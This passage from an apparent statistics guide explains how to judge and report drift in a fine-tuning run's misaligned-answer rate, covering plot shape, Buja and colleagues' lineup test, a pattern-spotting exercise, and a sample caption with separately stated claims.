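The shape of the plot may also affect how large a drift people see. Dehaene (2025), in *La perception des graphiques*, predicts that people see the trend of a cloud of points as its long axis, the line that minimises the squared perpendicular distances to the points (Deming regression). Stretching the plot changes the long axis's drift in percentage points, but not that of an ordinary fitted line, which minimises only the squared vertical distances. If Dehaene is right, viewers of the example would see a rise of about 3.2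 points on a plot 12 cm wide and 6 cm high with a vertical axis from 0% to 20%, and about 5.3 points on a square plot whose vertical axis covers only 15 points.

This is a calculation from his prediction, not an experiment on plot shapes, though the online-course paper cites earlier evidence that people judge correlations differently when the scale changes. Drawing the fitted line on the plot and printing its drift is an easy precaution.

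### Hiding the real curve in a lineup

*Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) turns judgement by eye into a statistical test modelled on a police lineup. To apply it to a training run, researchers simulate 19 trendless curves, put the real curve among them at a random position, and ask someone who has not seen the real curve to pick the panel that differs most. If the real curve comes from the same trendless process as the others, the viewer has a one in twenty chance of picking it, so a correct pick has a *p*-value of 0.05. All 20 panels need the same axes and the same smoothing.

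The researcher can also be the viewer, but only once, because anyone who has seen the real curve may recognise it. R Documentation's *The line-up protocol* describes a function that builds the panels and places the real plot at random, with 20 panels as the default.

The lineup is a fair test only if the decoys have the same kind of noise as the real curve. With decoys simulated from the example's noise, five or six of the 19 would drift by at least 3.0 points, and a viewer who always chose the steepest panel would almost never choose the real one. If the researchers had instead made the decoys by shuffling the 50 scores, the real curve would be the steepest almost half the time. It would also stand out as the only panel with slow swings.

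Viewers should therefore explain their choice. Buja and colleagues don't require a reason, but they expect most viewers to give one, and the reason identifies the feature that stood out. A reason such as "it climbs more than the others" supports a trend, while "it has a jump in the middle" suggests that the noise model is wrong or that something changed during the run. The main advantage of a lineup over a slope test is that it can detect surprises like this jump that nobody specified in advance.

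Several viewers give stronger evidence than one, but less than Buja and colleagues calculate by treating the viewers as independent. By their method, if all five viewers pick the real curve, the *p*-value is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But all five judge the same real curve, which may be unusual by luck. Even if each viewer gets a new set of decoys, they compare the real curve with only 95 decoys in total. If they all look for the same feature, the chance that the real curve shows it most strongly by luck is 1 in 96. If they all see the same decoys, that chance is 1 in 20.

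Buja and colleagues also suggest looking at simulated plots before opening the real one, an exercise they call the Rorschach, after the inkblot test. An administrator shows an analyst a series of trendless simulated curves, possibly with the real one among them, and records where the analyst sees a pattern. The share of trendless curves in which the analyst sees one measures their tendency to find patterns in noise. Even without an administrator, half an hour looking at simulated runs is good training for anyone who monitors many curves.

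### A caption and three sentences

A caption for the constructed example could read:

> The plot shows the share of misaligned answers during one fine-tuning run with one seed. Each dot is one of 50 evenly spaced checkpoints, measured with one answer to each of 200 fresh prompts. The bars show one standard error of evaluation noise (about 2.1 points). The line is a least-squares fit to the unsmoothed dots and rises 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.3 to +9.3, allowing for autocorrelation). The shaded band extends 3.0 points either side of the 10% average. This is the standard deviation of the dots around the line, which includes evaluation noise and wander but not differences between seeds. The dashed lines are 5 points either side of the average, the smallest change that would affect the team's decision.

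The text should then make each claim separately. For the example, the researchers could write:

- **Claim A:** "Checkpoint 50 gives more misaligned answers than checkpoint 1, with 11.5% against 8.5% on 5,000 fresh prompts each, a difference of 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.2)."
- **Claim B:** "The fitted line rises 3.0 points over this run (95% confidence interval −3.3 to +9.3), which is too imprecise to show whether the run has a lasting trend."
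- **Claim C:** "There is only one run with one seed, so the experiment does not show whether the recipe raises the misalignment rate."

"No significant drift" would be a poor replacement for the sentence about claim B, because many readers would take it to mean there was no drift. If the team later trained ten new runs whose drifts averaged 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 3.0, the sentence for claim C could become: "Across ten new runs with different seeds, the fitted line rose by 3.0 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 5.1)."

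The report should also list the numbers needed to check the analysis, ideally with a file of the raw scores so that others can try a different noise model.

| What to report | In the constructed example |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | 1, with one seed |
| Points per run | 50 checkpoints at even intervals |
| Answers per point | 200, one to each of 200 fresh prompts |
| Noise estimate and its source | 2.1 points of evaluation noise (binomial formula); 3.0 points of scatter around the fitted line |
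| Autocorrelation | 0.4 between neighbouring logged points |
| Drift and its interval | 3.0 points, 95% interval −3.3 to +9.3 |
| Choices made after seeing the data | Evaluating checkpoints 1 and 50 again |
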